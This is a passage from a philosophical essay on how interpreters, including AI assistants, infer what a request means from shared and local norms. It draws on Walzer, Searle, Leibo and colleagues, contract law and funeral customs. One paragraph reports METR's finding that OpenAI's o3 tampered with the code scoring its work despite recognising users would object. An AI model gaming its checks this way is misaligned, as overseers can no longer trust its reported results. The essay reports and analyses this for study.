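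He says little about how the three notions work, and the political theorist Steven Lukes, in *Synopsis of Winch*, calls his closing remarks on them "rather dark". The notions also fit rather badly with the idea that a society has one set of norms. *The Good and Bad in Sexual Relations* argues that people within a single modern society disagree deeply about sexual morality, so an interpreter could know which society a client came from and still not know her views on it.

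### Thick and thin morality

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, begins his book *Thick and Thin* (1994) with a news picture of marchers in Prague in 1989. Some of their placards said simply "Truth" or "Justice". Walzer understood at once what they meant and felt that he could have marched with them. They wanted the authorities to stop lying, end arbitrary arrests and stop giving party members privileges. But if the marchers had asked him to design a just health service for Czechoslovakia, he couldn't have done it without learning a great deal about what they thought people owed one another.

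Walzer calls what he had in common with the marchers *thin* morality, and each community's own full and detailed morality *thick*. He thinks morality is "thick from the beginning", and the thin part becomes visible on special occasions, such as when a crisis gives outsiders a reason to take sides. People naturally assume the reverse, that the thin part comes first and each culture builds on it.

Most requests depend on thick morality, the norms of a particular culture. Thin morality, the values that cultures share, forbids a funeral director to rob the corpse or cheat the widow, but almost everything he does for her in the following week comes from local custom. Thin morality is more useful for deciding which requests to refuse.

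Walzer's claim about which part of morality comes first also matters less to an interpreter than to a moral philosopher. He accepts that a thin morality exists and that people from different cultures can recognise it in one another. If it exists, an interpreter can rely on it, whether it is the foundation of every culture's morality or only what those moralities happen to have in common.

### Norms as approval and disapproval

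Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, apply Walzer's idea to AI in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They think researchers should spend less effort looking for values that AI systems and all humans could share, and more on how people with different values manage to live together. They say people do this by having a sense of what is *appropriate* in each situation, and so act one way with friends, another with family and another at the office.

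They define a norm in terms of conventions and sanctions. A *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because others have done it before. A *sanction* is anything that conveys approval or disapproval, from a smile to a prison sentence. A behaviour is normative when a convention of sanctioning encourages it, or discourages its opposite, among a large group of people who may be strangers to one another. On this account, "I didn't mean that sort of game" is a mild sanction, and the norm about children and dice consists of many such remarks.

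Some norms are explicit, like laws and proverbs. Others are implicit, like how close to stand to someone in conversation. People agree about who is standing too close, but nobody could write down a rule that fits all the cases. Leibo and colleagues treat norms among family and friends separately, because what is appropriate among them depends on their history together. They would say that the family worked out for itself the rule keeping the dead man's two brothers apart at his funeral.

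They also hold that norms are often arbitrary. In this they disagree with Winch, who objected to basing ethics on approval and disapproval regardless of what people approve of. He thought it incoherent to imagine a society that felt about hair length the way ours feels about sexual conduct. The biblical story of Samson, whose hair nobody was allowed to cut, seems to be a counterexample, but Winch says it makes sense only because the hair is connected with other things, mostly relations between the sexes.

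The dispute matters when a new case comes up. Suppose an observer has recorded every occasion on which adults in one town told children off for gambling. He will know that dice are forbidden and that the raffle at the school fair is fine. He may not know whether a video game that sells mystery prizes is allowed, because that depends on what the adults were worried about. Leibo and colleagues can answer this with their model of human decision-making as *predictive pattern completion*, in which the brain, rather like a language model, continues a situation in the way that earlier ones suggest. Someone who had seen enough cases might then get the new one right without being able to say why. It is hard to settle by argument whether that amounts to seeing the point of the rule or only resembles it.

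### Is there a shared core?

Leibo and colleagues follow Walzer in denying that our detailed local moralities rest on a core that all humans share. They argue mostly from how morality feels. A person who breaks one of her culture's more accidental rules feels it as strongly as if she had broken one that every culture has, and she can't easily tell the two kinds apart. Leibo and colleagues also reject Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, because it treats moral disagreements as misunderstandings that enough knowledge and thought would remove. In their view, some disagreements will never go away, and societies hold together because they have courts, legislatures and norms for handling conflict.

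The second point is persuasive about how societies work. The first doesn't show that there is no shared core. Native speakers of English can't tell by introspection which features of their grammar appear in every language, but linguists can find out by comparing languages. Rules probably don't all feel alike, either. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and others found that children think hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher said so. Researchers still argue about how well this distinction holds outside Western countries.

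The paper also offers a reason to expect moralities to converge. Every group has to share resources and get people to contribute to common projects, which the paper suggests may be why norms in most cultures so often restrain selfishness. Its position is therefore closer to Walzer's than its wording implies, since it rules out a common foundation but leaves room for common results.

The authors distinguish what is appropriate from what is good, noting that people once considered slavery appropriate. How an interpreter should treat harmful local norms is a separate question.

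### The robot janitor

The paper's example of a cleaning robot bears most directly on requests. In 2016 a group of AI safety researchers used such a robot to illustrate how hard it is to say what we want. It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray mobile phone, and make many other choices, without anyone writing a rule for each object. At the time, researchers assumed that a designer would give the robot a numerical goal to maximise. It is easy to write such a goal for "a clean room" but hard to write one for "a clean room, subject to common sense".

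Leibo and colleagues say that language models have changed this. A model has already learned that wrappers seldom belong to anyone and phones usually do, so its user can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. They no longer expect such a system to be indifferent to side effects. They think it goes wrong because it loses track of its role.

In the instruction, "janitor" stands for a large body of knowledge about cleaning and also limits the methods. Janitors use mops and bin bags and don't knock down walls to reach dust. A rescuer gives the same protection by keeping to doors, stairs and ladders, but here the user gets it by naming an occupation, without having to list the permitted methods.

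The example less clearly supports *local* norms in particular. Knowing that a phone probably has an owner who wants it back takes very little local knowledge, since people in most places understand property and loss. Local norms determine what to do with the phone next, such as leaving it on the desk, taking it to reception or handing it to the police. A human janitor learns this from a supervisor in the first week of the job. Language models are trained on text from everywhere, so we can't tell from their success with wrappers and phones whether they are relying on something universal, on the norms of American offices, or on both.

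The claim about indifference now looks too optimistic. Leibo and colleagues relied on the fact that the leading systems had learned mainly by imitating human language, not through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests leading AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes tampered with the code that scored its work, or otherwise raised its score without doing the task. When METR asked the model whether one such trick was what the user would have wanted, it consistently answered no, so it could evidently identify the norm. METR's tasks are unusual, and its results don't show how often this happens with ordinary requests. But they are what Yudkowsky's 2024 note would lead one to expect, because a system can understand what people want without being motivated by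 it.

In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) tested the instruction to behave as a local person would by telling GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India. They gave it 72 two-option survey questions and compared its answers with those of real people in each country. On their similarity score, where higher is better, the results ranged from 0.58 for India, when the model answered directly, to 0.71 for the United States and Japan, when it reasoned first. When they asked it to write an editorial or speak on a radio show instead, they couldn't tell which side it was taking in 29% to 40% of cases.

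Bravansky and colleagues conclude that a model's fit with a culture depends on how people use the model. Most of the differences between formats are small, though, and the margins of error overlap, so the evidence for this is weak. The study also measures opinions about public questions, which are not the same as the norms that determine whether someone has done what a person asked. Still, it suggests that naming a community in the prompt isn't enough to make a model think as that community's members do.

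### Trade usage

Courts hearing commercial disputes have been testing the view that local norms are enough for much longer than AI researchers have. They regularly have to decide what one stranger's words required of another, and one of the two loses money as a result.

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute on business transactions that every American state has adopted at least in part. Section 1-303 defines a *usage of trade* as a practice that people in a place, vocation or trade observe so regularly that a party is justified in expecting it in the deal in question. Such a usage can explain, add to or qualify the words of an agreement. It applies to people in the trade and to anyone who knows of it or should. Older English law recognised a custom only if it was ancient and universal. The Code's official comment drops both conditions, so it is enough that most "decent dealers" currently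 follow the practice, even if some who cut corners do not.

A local norm, or usage of trade, can add a large exception to the apparent terms of a contract. Nanakuli, a paving contractor in Hawaii, had agreed to buy asphalt from Shell at Shell's posted price at the time of delivery. In 1974 Shell raised the price from $44 to $76 a ton. Nanakuli argued that suppliers to the paving trade on Oahu always kept to the old price for jobs a contractor had already bid on. A jury agreed, and in 1981 a federal appeals court upheld its verdict.

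The Code nevertheless ranks trade usage last. If the different kinds of evidence can't be reconciled, the express terms of the agreement come first, followed by the parties' conduct under this contract and then their conduct under earlier ones. The norm of the trade is a default, and anything more specific to the parties overrides it.

American agency law, which governs people who act on another's behalf, has a similar order. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, an agent who knows what the principal means by their instructions must read them that way. Otherwise, the agent must read them as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty to the principal.

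Suppose a restaurant owner tells her buyer to get fifty chickens for Saturday. He knows she always means roasting birds, although market dealers also use the word for old hens, so he must buy roasting birds. If he is new and doesn't know her habits, he should consider what the restaurant serves, what the word usually means in the trade, and whether he can call her. Having a friend who sells old hens doesn't justify buying them, even if "chickens" technically covers them.

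So the law doesn't treat knowledge of local norms as sufficient. When the agent knows what the principal means, her meaning comes before the local norm. The law also requires the agent to read her words loyally, which is closer to caring about her than to knowing local norms. Loyalty is itself a norm of American agency law, as a defender of local norms could point out, but it isn't specific to the poultry trade, and the buyer needs it in any trade he might work in.

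### What is chicken?

The norm of a trade can itself be in doubt, as it was in *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp.* (1960). A Swiss company had agreed to buy frozen American chickens in two weight classes from a New York firm. In the first shipment, the heavier birds, of 2½ to 3 pounds, were stewing chickens, which are older and too tough to fry. Judge Henry Friendly, who opened his opinion with the question "what is chicken?", had to decide between the buyer's claim that the word meant a young bird suitable for broiling or frying and the seller's claim that it meant any chicken of the right weight and quality.

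The contract didn't specify whether "chicken" meant only young birds. The buyer argued that birds in the lighter class could only be young, so the heavier ones should be young too. Judge Friendly replied that someone who sells apples in two sizes can use a different kind of apple for each. The two sides had exchanged cables in German, and the buyer said it had deliberately used the English word "chicken" because the German *Huhn* covers both broilers and stewing birds. But the seller's witness said he had asked the buyer's agent what kind of chickens he wanted, and the agent had answered any kind, then confirmed that he meant *Huhn*.

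The buyer then tried to prove a usage of the trade. Friendly applied the older New York law, which demanded strong proof of a custom, especially against a newcomer to the trade like the seller. Three witnesses testified for the buyer that "chicken" meant a young bird, but two of them hadn't relied on that meaning in their own work. One, who bought for a chain of Swiss cooperatives, took care to write "broiler" when he wanted broilers. Another worked for a company that had supplied the seller, and when the seller asked him for "chickens", he had asked whether it wanted fowl or frying chickens. One of the seller's witnesses, who ran a processing plant, said that everything except a goose, a duck and a turkey was a chicken. Department of Agriculture regulations also counted stewing hens as chickens.

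Friendly also gave some weight to the price. The buyer was paying 33 cents a pound for the heavier birds when young birds of that size cost 35 to 37 cents and the seller could get stewing birds for 30. He reasoned that the buyer must have expected the seller to make a profit, not deliberately take a loss. He dismissed the claim because the buyer had to prove the narrower meaning and hadn't done so. He later suggested that it might have been better to say that each side had reasonably meant something different, though the buyer would still have borne the loss.

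The trade had no single norm that could decide the case. People in it coped by asking one another, which worked better than relying on the usage that some of them claimed to share. Friendly's point about price rested on the assumption that a business doesn't knowingly sell at a loss without a reason, which someone outside the poultry trade could have told him. That assumption is a very widespread expectation about people's motives, though a strict localist might call it a norm of commerce.

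### Did the merchants have a custom?

Lisa Bernstein, an American legal scholar, has argued that the problem in *Frigaliment* is common. In "The Questionable Empirical Basis of Article 2's Incorporation Strategy" (1999), she studied how merchants in the hay, grain, textile and silk trades tried to write down their customs around 1900. Trade association records show that the merchants disagreed about basic terms and practices. She concluded that the kind of industry-wide usages the Code assumes may often not have existed, even in fairly close-knit trades. In "Custom in the Courts" (2015), a study of court decisions, she found that parties usually tried to prove a usage with their own or their employees' testimony, and seldom with more independent evidence.

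Her evidence is a serious problem for the view that an interpreter can simply look up the norms of a trade. It is weaker evidence that merchants had no norms in common, because associations argue about the customs that cause trouble, and a practice that everybody follows without thinking rarely appears in the minutes. Merchants in one town may also agree among themselves but differ from merchants in the next. The Code allows for this by recognising the usages of a place.

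Other scholars have questioned what she was looking for. In "Do Trade Customs Exist?" (2000), Richard Craswell argued that a custom need not be a simple rule. It may consist of experienced people's judgments about what is reasonable in each case, and they could often agree on those judgments even if they couldn't agree on how to word a rule. Such customs would be like the implicit norms that Leibo and colleagues describe. A committee would probably also fail to write down how close to stand in conversation. Craswell's argument defends the idea of custom but makes it harder to use, because an outsider would need an expert's judgment rather than a list of rules.

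Jody Kraus and Steven Walt, in a defence of the Code published in the same book, pointed out that courts will make mistakes under any method. If courts ignored custom, merchants would have to write far more into every contract, which also costs money. Bernstein's evidence about mistakes therefore doesn't settle which method is cheaper overall. Similarly, an assistant that makes a default assumption about what its user wants will sometimes be wrong, but the user might be worse off having to spell everything out.

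An earlier finding of Bernstein's is harder to reconcile with this view. In "Merchant Law in a Merchant Court" (1996), she studied how arbitrators in the grain trade settled disputes between members of their association. They kept closely to the written contracts and trade rules, even though the members were often much more flexible with one another in practice. Bernstein's explanation is that merchants follow one set of norms while a relationship is going well and want a different set enforced once it has broken down. A buyer may repeatedly accept late deliveries from a supplier he likes without complaint. He hasn't thereby agreed to late deliveries, and he may want to insist on the agreed date if they fall out.

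Someone who learned this buyer's norms from what he approved and disapproved of would probably conclude that he doesn't mind late deliveries. If the buyer then asked an assistant to arrange a shipment for the first of the month, and it let the supplier send the grain on the fourth because the buyer had never objected to delays, it would have mistaken a favour for a rule. To avoid this, the assistant would have to know why the buyer hadn't objected.

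## The view that a shared layer and a local layer are both needed

According to the third view, an interpreter needs both the understanding that all humans have and the understanding that comes from living or working among particular people. Someone who knew nothing about grain could guess why the buyer had let his supplier deliver late, since people in most places go easier on those they like, but only someone in the trade would know how late a load can be before it causes trouble.

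The usual starting point for this view is *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) by the American philosopher John Searle. He uses "the Background" to mean the abilities and know-how that people use without thinking about them. The background of a request means something slightly different here, since it includes facts, such as the father's dislike of lilies in the funeral request.

### Cutting grass and cutting cake

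Searle argues that a sentence, a belief or a wish has a definite application only against a set of such capacities. For an order, the application is what has to happen for it to count as obeyed, which he calls its *conditions of satisfaction*. Suppose a woman tells a man to cut the grass and he stabs it with a knife, or she tells him to cut the cake and he runs over it with a lawnmower. In both cases he hasn't done what she asked, though he may know what every word means.

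"Cut" means the same thing for grass and for cake, so the difference in what the order requires must come from somewhere else. Searle tests this by putting several things that can be cut into one sentence. One can say that General Electric has invented a device that will cut grass, cake, cloth and skin, but adding salaries to the list turns the sentence into a bad joke, because cutting a salary is a different use of the word. Recanati (2002), in *The limits of expressibility*, adds that a change of circumstances can change the right response. At a firm that slices grass into strips for customers who want a lawn in a hurry, an employee told to cut the grass would be wrong to fetch a mower.

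Searle's other well-known case is a restaurant order, "Bring me a steak with fried potatoes." He takes it for granted that nobody will encase the steak in concrete, stuff it into his pockets, spread it over his head or deliver it to his house. He didn't say any of this, and he couldn't have ruled out every mishap, because the list has no end and each addition to the order could itself be misread. If he added "on a plate, at my table", a waiter who didn't know what restaurants are for could nail the plate to the underside of the table.

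Yudkowsky's man outside the burning building had the same trouble with his list of forbidden outcomes. Yudkowsky concludes that whoever grants the wish must share the man's values, while Searle concludes that whoever takes the order must have certain abilities.

In 1969 Searle held that people can in principle say whatever they can mean. Recanati argues that this principle, at face value, contradicts Searle's later thesis about the Background, though Searle denied it. A weaker version is consistent with the thesis. It holds that people can state outright what they would otherwise only imply, but that the statement will itself depend on the Background. The woman on the phone to the funeral director is roughly in this position. She can say "no lilies", but he still has to understand that she means the wreaths and not the pattern on the chapel curtains.

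Some orders have no application at all. Most people told to "Go cut that mountain" would know the words but have no idea what to do. Searle says it would be easy to invent a practice that gave the order a clear sense. He also considers a rival explanation that he finds powerful. On this view, the order's meaning is already complete, habit only adds expectations about the usual way of cutting things, and the right answer is "How do you want me to cut it?" He replies that if the sentence were merely incomplete, further sentences ought to bring us closer to completeness, and they don't.

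Beyer, in *Meaning, Context, and Background* (2015), holds that listeners who lack the relevant know-how can still grasp what a statement literally says. Pacholik-Żuromska, in *Grasping Meaning* (2015), objects that such listeners would have to believe everything they heard, because they couldn't tell when a speaker was wrong. This dispute matters less for requests than for the theory of meaning. A receptionist can write down "cut the mountain" and pass it on without knowing what it involves, but the contractor who gets the note has to find out what local people do to mountains, whether or not that is part of what the words mean.

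### The deep part and the local part

In *Intentionality* (1983), and again in his 1992 book, Searle divides the Background into two parts. The *deep Background* is common to all human beings, and the rest belongs to local cultural practices. He says that differences in local practices make translation between languages difficult, while the deep Background "makes it possible at all". His example is a dinner party in Proust at the house of the aristocratic Guermantes. A modern reader will find some of what happens there puzzling, but she can take it for granted that the guests aren't stuffing the food in their ears.

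Hutto (2012), in *Exposing the background*, keeps the division between a deep part and a local part but redescribes both. He takes the deep part to be biological, consisting of bodily capacities that are directed at the world but don't represent it as being one way or another. The local part frames our everyday understanding of what people are doing, and he traces it to a community's narrative practices, which people don't engage in by following rules. If he is right, a funeral director who has read *Faith at end of life* may know enough about Hindu funerals to arrange a good one, but he lacks the understanding a Hindu gets from a lifetime of hearing about them.

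Searle's division between shared and local background suggests a theory of requests, though he wasn't offering one. The shared layer rules out absurd readings, and the local layer selects among the reasonable ones. When a customer orders steak and fried potatoes, shared human understanding is enough to rule out a steak encased in concrete. Local practice determines whether the potatoes are chips or slices, how pink the steak should be, and whether the customer pays before eating.

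"Excludes" describes the outcome, not the waiter's reasoning. Searle warns against supposing that understanding always involves an act of interpretation, and the possibility of concrete never occurs to a waiter. Searle also notes that people frame their intentions at the level of their skill. A beginner on skis has to intend to put weight on the downhill ski, while an expert intends to ski the slope, and a racing coach can talk to her about gates. Similarly, how much a request must spell out depends on the listener's skill. The daughter can say only "Arrange my father's funeral" because she is talking to a funeral director. She would have to tell a neighbour's teenage son much more, but she still wouldn't need to mention concrete.

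The division also explains the kind of mistake that strangers make. The bikes that Niel's assistant found were wrong for him, but each was one that somebody might want. Hospital staff who wash a Hindu's body before his family arrives have done something reasonable that is wrong for this family. The Outcome Pump, which had neither layer, made a different kind of mistake when it blew up the building.

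### Darius's question

Herodotus, in A. D. Godley's translation (1920), argues that Cambyses, a Persian king who mocked other people's religion and customs, must have been mad, because if all nations had to choose the best customs in the world, each would choose its own. As proof he tells a famous story about funerals. Darius, a later king, asked some Greeks at his court what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers, and they said they wouldn't do it at any price. He then asked some Indians called the Callatiae, who did eat their dead parents, what would make them burn their fathers instead. They cried out that he shouldn't speak of anything so horrible.

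The story is doubtful as history, because Herodotus wrote decades after Darius died and it suits his argument very well. But it isn't far-fetched. Until the 1960s the Wari', a people of western Brazil, ate part of the bodies of their dead. Relatives by marriage did this, not the dead person's children, and some who remembered the practice told the anthropologist Beth Conklin that they found it kinder than leaving someone in the cold ground.

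The two-layer view explains much of the scene at court. The Greeks followed the conversation with the Callatiae through interpreters, so they understood the words for fathers, fire and eating, much as Searle would expect. Both groups also thought that a son has a duty to his dead father that no amount of money can cancel. On that view, the duty belongs to the shared layer, and local custom specifies how to fulfil it.

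The word "absurd" causes more difficulty. Suppose a Callatian had asked a Greek friend to do right by his father's body. The Greek would have classed eating it with the steak in concrete, not as one sane option among several. A Callatian asked to do the same for a Greek's father would have classed burning the body there too. Each would have put the other's ordinary practice among the readings that being human is supposed to exclude. A defender can save the theory by defining an absurd reading as one that people everywhere would reject, but then a person can't conclude that a reading is absurd from the fact that it appals him.

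### Left for the birds

A Greek who gave up the rule against eating the dead might fall back on a weaker one, that people who care about their dead don't leave them to the animals. In Greek literature, this is about the worst thing that can happen to a body. The *Iliad* opens with dead heroes as food for dogs and birds, and Sophocles's Antigone goes to her death for burying a brother whose body the king wanted left to the animals.

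Yet many Tibetan Buddhists practise *sky burial*. The family has the body carried to an open site, where a specialist cuts it up for the vultures. They regard this as a last gift to living creatures and take it as a bad sign if the birds won't eat. Parsis in Mumbai have traditionally laid out their dead in stone towers, also for vultures. A Tibetan daughter who says "Make sure the birds leave nothing" could be making a proper request, though the same words from a Greek soldier would be a threat.

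So a prohibition that looked universal from Athens was local as well. The two cases leave only a vague rule, that people treat their dead with some deliberate care, which is close to Winch's observation that every society has to come to terms with death. Funerals may be an unfair test, though, since Herodotus presumably chose an extreme example. If Darius had asked the two groups what he would have to pay them to push the mourners into the fire, both would probably have refused.

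### Is the shared layer too thin?

If the shared layer excludes only what nobody would propose, it seems useless to a funeral director. It doesn't help him choose between burial and cremation, or with nearly any other choice. It rules out things he wouldn't do anyway, such as setting the coffin in concrete as a joke.

Defenders can say that the shared layer seems to do nothing only because everyone involved already has it. An interpreter without it would have to be told about the concrete, and then about everything else. This is true, but it makes the shared layer important mainly for very strange interpreters, and defenders who argue this way concede that the local layer settles nearly every choice that comes up between humans.

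A better argument for needing both layers comes from how people learn local norms. Even if those norms already include whatever is universal, as a localist can say, an interpreter has to learn them from a limited number of examples. Suppose an apprentice funeral director has watched three Hindu funerals, and each time the family cremated the body, the mourners wore white and the hearse had a dented door. He will conclude that the cremation matters and the dent doesn't, though he saw both every time, and he will probably wonder about the white clothes and ask. He can make these judgments because he already has some idea of what people care about when someone dies.

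This doesn't show that his starting point is universal. He may have learned it at funerals in his own family, in which case one local layer is helping him learn another. Showing that it comes from being human would require evidence that newcomers from very different places pick out the same things as important, which philosophers can't establish by reflection alone. Still, a shared layer could help people learn local norms even if it never decides a particular request.

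### From capacities to values

Searle's examples of the deep Background, the things people take for granted at the deepest level, are about bodies and objects. People can walk, things stay where they are, and an axe made of butter won't chop wood. None of these is a value. Even the rule about food and ears may be only a fact about anatomy. Anyone who cites the deep Background as evidence for universal human values therefore needs a further argument.

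The steak example shows the gap. A waiter could spread a steak over a customer's head, but he doesn't because the customer would hate it, and that is a fact about what people want. A lawnmower can cut a cake, in a sense, but whoever asked for it to be cut was hoping to eat it.

Searle's Background includes dispositions and ways of behaving as well as skills, so it has some room for wants and norms. In *Social Rules and the Social Background*, Schmitz (2013) includes among the Background's typical elements our sense that we could ask a passer-by for directions and our sense that some remarks would be out of place. Schmitz also describes Searle's explanation of how people follow rules they never think about. An experienced baseball player who hits the ball runs to first base from habit. He has the habit because the rules require him to run, so it is "sensitive to the rule structure" without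 being a rule in his head. A funeral director could similarly develop a habit of lowering his voice near a coffin.

Schmitz doubts that Searle can have all this and still call the Background unconscious and non-intentional, meaning that it isn't about anything. If Background dispositions never show up in what people consciously do and feel, it is unclear what they contribute. If they do show up there, they are as conscious and intentional as the actions they produce, and the thesis amounts only to the observation that people can do things. Schmitz suggests that a sense that a remark would be out of place does have content, though the person hasn't put it into concepts. Values fit more easily into this kind of Background, because feeling that something is wrong is at least the beginning of a judgment. They fit badly into Hutto's version, in which the deep part has no content at all.

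However, an interpreter of requests may not need the Background to contain values. He only needs the ability to tell what people can't bear, and a waiter who privately thinks it would be hilarious to put the steak on the customer's head has this ability as fully as a kind waiter does. With this point added, Searle's distinction supports the claim that an interpreter must know about some very widely shared aversions, but it gives no reason to think that he must care about them.

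Searle would have denied that a computer has even this ability. He treats the Background as a matter of brain physiology, and he argued that running a program is never sufficient for understanding. The view that interpreting requests takes both a shared layer and a local one doesn't depend on this. A diner whose software books him a sensible table has what he asked for, whether or not the software has a Background in Searle's sense. The difference would matter if a program without a Background failed in cases that no human would get wrong, which testing could show.

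### Taking one's own Background for everyone's

People can't feel where the shared layer ends and the local layer begins. Radman (2013), in *The Background*, points out that we effortlessly change our manners all day as we go from being a patient to being a neighbour or a driver. Norms about how to dress in the bathroom or at a cocktail party have become part of the background, so they no longer need conscious thought.

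The shared and local layers are easy to confuse, even in Searle's own list. He names home delivery alongside concrete and petrified meat, and a man ordering steak in a restaurant would expect none of them. But a man who says the same words into a telephone may well expect the steak at his door, so the assumption that it won't be delivered there depends on a particular way of buying food. Asking what a person had to be taught doesn't separate the layers either. Searle remarks that he was taught the rules of baseball and which side of the road to drive on, but never any rules for walking. Yet hardly anyone is taught how close to stand to a stranger, and that distance varies from place to place.

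The missing boundary is better evidence that interpreters will put it in the wrong place than that there is no shared core, as Leibo and colleagues took it to be. *On Searle On The Background Of Communication*, Gallay's 1996 doctoral thesis, explains how this leads to misunderstanding. People interpret each other mainly by attributing their own Background to the other person. This works to the extent that all humans share some basic capacities, and it fails where the other person's Background is different. The speaker can't give much warning, because she isn't aware of which capacities her words depend on. For example, a nurse may wash a Hindu's body without thinking to ask the family, who hadn't thought to say anything.

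An interpreter can partly correct for this by comparing communities. Anyone who has read Herodotus has reason to distrust his own revulsion as a guide to what another family wants, and to ask a question before he refuses a request or quietly changes it to what he thinks is better. But this helps only when the interpreter feels some revulsion or surprise, and the nurse feels neither. She has to know beforehand that customs about death differ. Winch's short list of subjects on which customs differ would be more useful to her than her sense of what is normal.

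Gallay's definition also makes it harder to speak of layers. It describes the Background as the speaker's *own* set of capacities, some innate and some acquired. Strictly speaking, then, each speaker has a separate Background, and "shared" and "local" only describe how far these Backgrounds overlap. Two sisters who grew up in the same house and the same church may disagree about whether a joke belongs in their father's eulogy, and their community may have no custom that settles the question.

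## The view that only the individual needs to be known

The fourth view holds that, for most requests, an interpreter should learn what the particular person tends to mean and ask her when he isn't sure. He doesn't need to consider what humans in general or members of her culture would want. For example, a celebrant can't tell from the two sisters' upbringing which of them wants the joke in the eulogy, so he has to know the sisters themselves.

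The view combines a claim about authority with a claim about knowledge. The claim about authority is that an interpreter should follow what a woman means even when it conflicts with the norms of her community. American agency law largely follows this rule, since it puts a principal's known meaning ahead of trade usage. The claim about knowledge is that an interpreter can find out what she means without already knowing much about people or her community. The first claim is easy to accept, at least when her request harms nobody else, but the second is much harder to establish.

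### Do what I mean and check

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, developed a version of this view for AI in 2024 and revisited it in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). He thinks developers will probably design the first AI systems with general, human-level abilities to follow instructions, and that this is safer than trying to make them pursue human values. He calls this goal "do what I mean and check". Such a system learns what its user tends to mean by what she says and aims to carry that out, rather than studying what she wants out of life and pursuing it for her.

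Herd takes a good employee as his model. When his boss first asks him for a set of reports, he repeats back which reports he will prepare, where he will get the figures and when he will finish. If she tells him to increase sales of one product, he doesn't take customers away from another to do it. Even if he is certain she longs for a holiday, he won't arrange cover for her without asking. If she wants a European division, he shows her the plans before he spends the budget, and he keeps his phone on in case she changes her mind.

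This view has clear attractions. Nobody has to settle what is good for humanity before building the system, and the user can ask the system what it is planning and catch misunderstandings while they are still small. There is also a commercial reason to expect such systems, since people pay for an assistant that serves their own purposes, and few would subscribe to one that worked on whatever was best for the world.

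But the good employee knows before his first day, without being told, that the firm cares about its total sales and that it would be presumptuous to book a colleague's holiday. Herd doesn't deny this. He expects the system to learn what people mean mainly by predicting what they say and do, and he estimated in 2024, without giving a source, that language models already understood people more than 90% of the time. His proposal removes human values from the system's goal but still relies on knowledge of people. It therefore supports the claim about authority but not the claim about knowledge, which would require an employee who could do his job well without ever having met other people.

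### Levels of understanding

The *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* is AI alignment researchers' scale for how well a system understands what its user wants. Its running example is an instruction to cure someone's cancer. The last two columns below separate knowledge of people in general from knowledge of the person giving the instruction, a distinction the hierarchy doesn't make.

| Level | What the system does | What it must know about people in general | What it must know about this person |
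|---|---|---|---|
| No understanding | Offers plans that remove the cancer and kill the patient, which the user has to veto | Nothing | Nothing |
| Do what you don't know I dislike | Seals the blood vessels it cuts without being told to | What people usually care about, such as health | Nothing |
| Do what you know I understood | Points out where the plan will have results the user doesn't expect | How people form expectations | What she thinks will happen |
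| Do what I know I mean | Works out why she wants the cure | Human psychology, perhaps from reading what people write online | Her motives |
| Do what I don't know I mean | Notices that a fact she lacks might change her mind, and warns her | What sort of fact changes people's minds | What she knows and how she would take the news |
| Extrapolated volition | Does what she would ask for if she were as clever as the system | How people's wishes change as they learn and reflect | Her whole outlook, and how it would develop |

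A system at the second level has only general knowledge. Information about its individual user comes at the third level, but general knowledge is enough to prevent the worst mistakes, such as killing a patient.

The scale is a way of sorting designs and doesn't prove that every system must learn in this order. A spam filter that learns from one man's clicks comes close to relying on information about him alone. It works because he sorts thousands of messages into only two categories, and a mistake wastes only a few seconds of his time. But a funeral director helping a daughter bury her father has no earlier funerals for him to learn from. He has to guess what she wants from how she talks about other things, and to do that he needs some idea of how people's attitudes are related.

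### Knowing what to ask

Defenders of the individual view will say that the director can ask her. The objection to this is that asking also takes prior knowledge:

1. Every request leaves points open, and on each one the interpreter must either use his own judgment or ask.
2. He can't ask about all of them, because there is no end to them, and each answer will leave further points open.
3. So he has to pick out the points that might matter to this person.
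4. He can't get her to pick them out for him, because she takes most of them for granted and doesn't think of them.
5. So he has to rely on what he already believes about what people, or people like her, care about.

*Intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, emphasizes the first two steps. It adds that an AI that asks for clarification must eventually decide to stop asking and act, and that it should not be badly wrong about its developers' intentions when it does.

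Suppose that arranging the funeral involves forty choices with two options each, and that each question takes half a minute. If the choices are independent, the director can ask about all of them in only twenty minutes. But some choices depend on others. Either of the quarrelling brothers may carry the coffin, for example, but not both together. Asking about all 780 pairs of choices would take six and a half hours, and asking about all 9,880 groups of three would take about three and a half days. Orthodox Jewish and Muslim families usually want the burial to happen well before then.

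This count is generous to the view, because it starts from a list of forty choices that somebody has already drawn up. A director who assumed nothing wouldn't have the list, and would have no reason to ask about burial before asking which foot the bearers should start on or whether the hearse should have an even number of seats. The ten rows of the funeral table were easy to write only because people who have been to funerals know what can go wrong at them.

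People can also ask careful questions about the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an account of a dispute between Yudkowsky's institute and Stuart Russell's AI safety group at Berkeley, describes a hypothetical AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. It might ask people whether they like blue but never whether they want paperclips. A hospital nurse could make the same mistake on a smaller scale by asking a Hindu family what soap they would like her to use on their father's body. She knows that families differ, but hasn't realised that this family would want to wash him themselves.

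The objection shows that an interpreter needs some prior idea of what matters, but it leaves open where that idea comes from. The nurse lacked local knowledge, while a director who asked about the bearers' feet before asking about burial would lack something much more widely shared. *Intent alignment seems incoherent* goes further, arguing that an AI that settled every ambiguity as its developers would wish would in effect carry out their coherent extrapolated volition, and that anything less would eventually go wrong. That seems too strong as a claim about requests in general. Funeral directors regularly stop asking and act, and they mostly get it right without knowing what their clients would want after ideal reflection. The essay, though, is about AI that does alignment research better than the best humans, where there may be nobody able to notice a mistake.

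### Correcting mistakes

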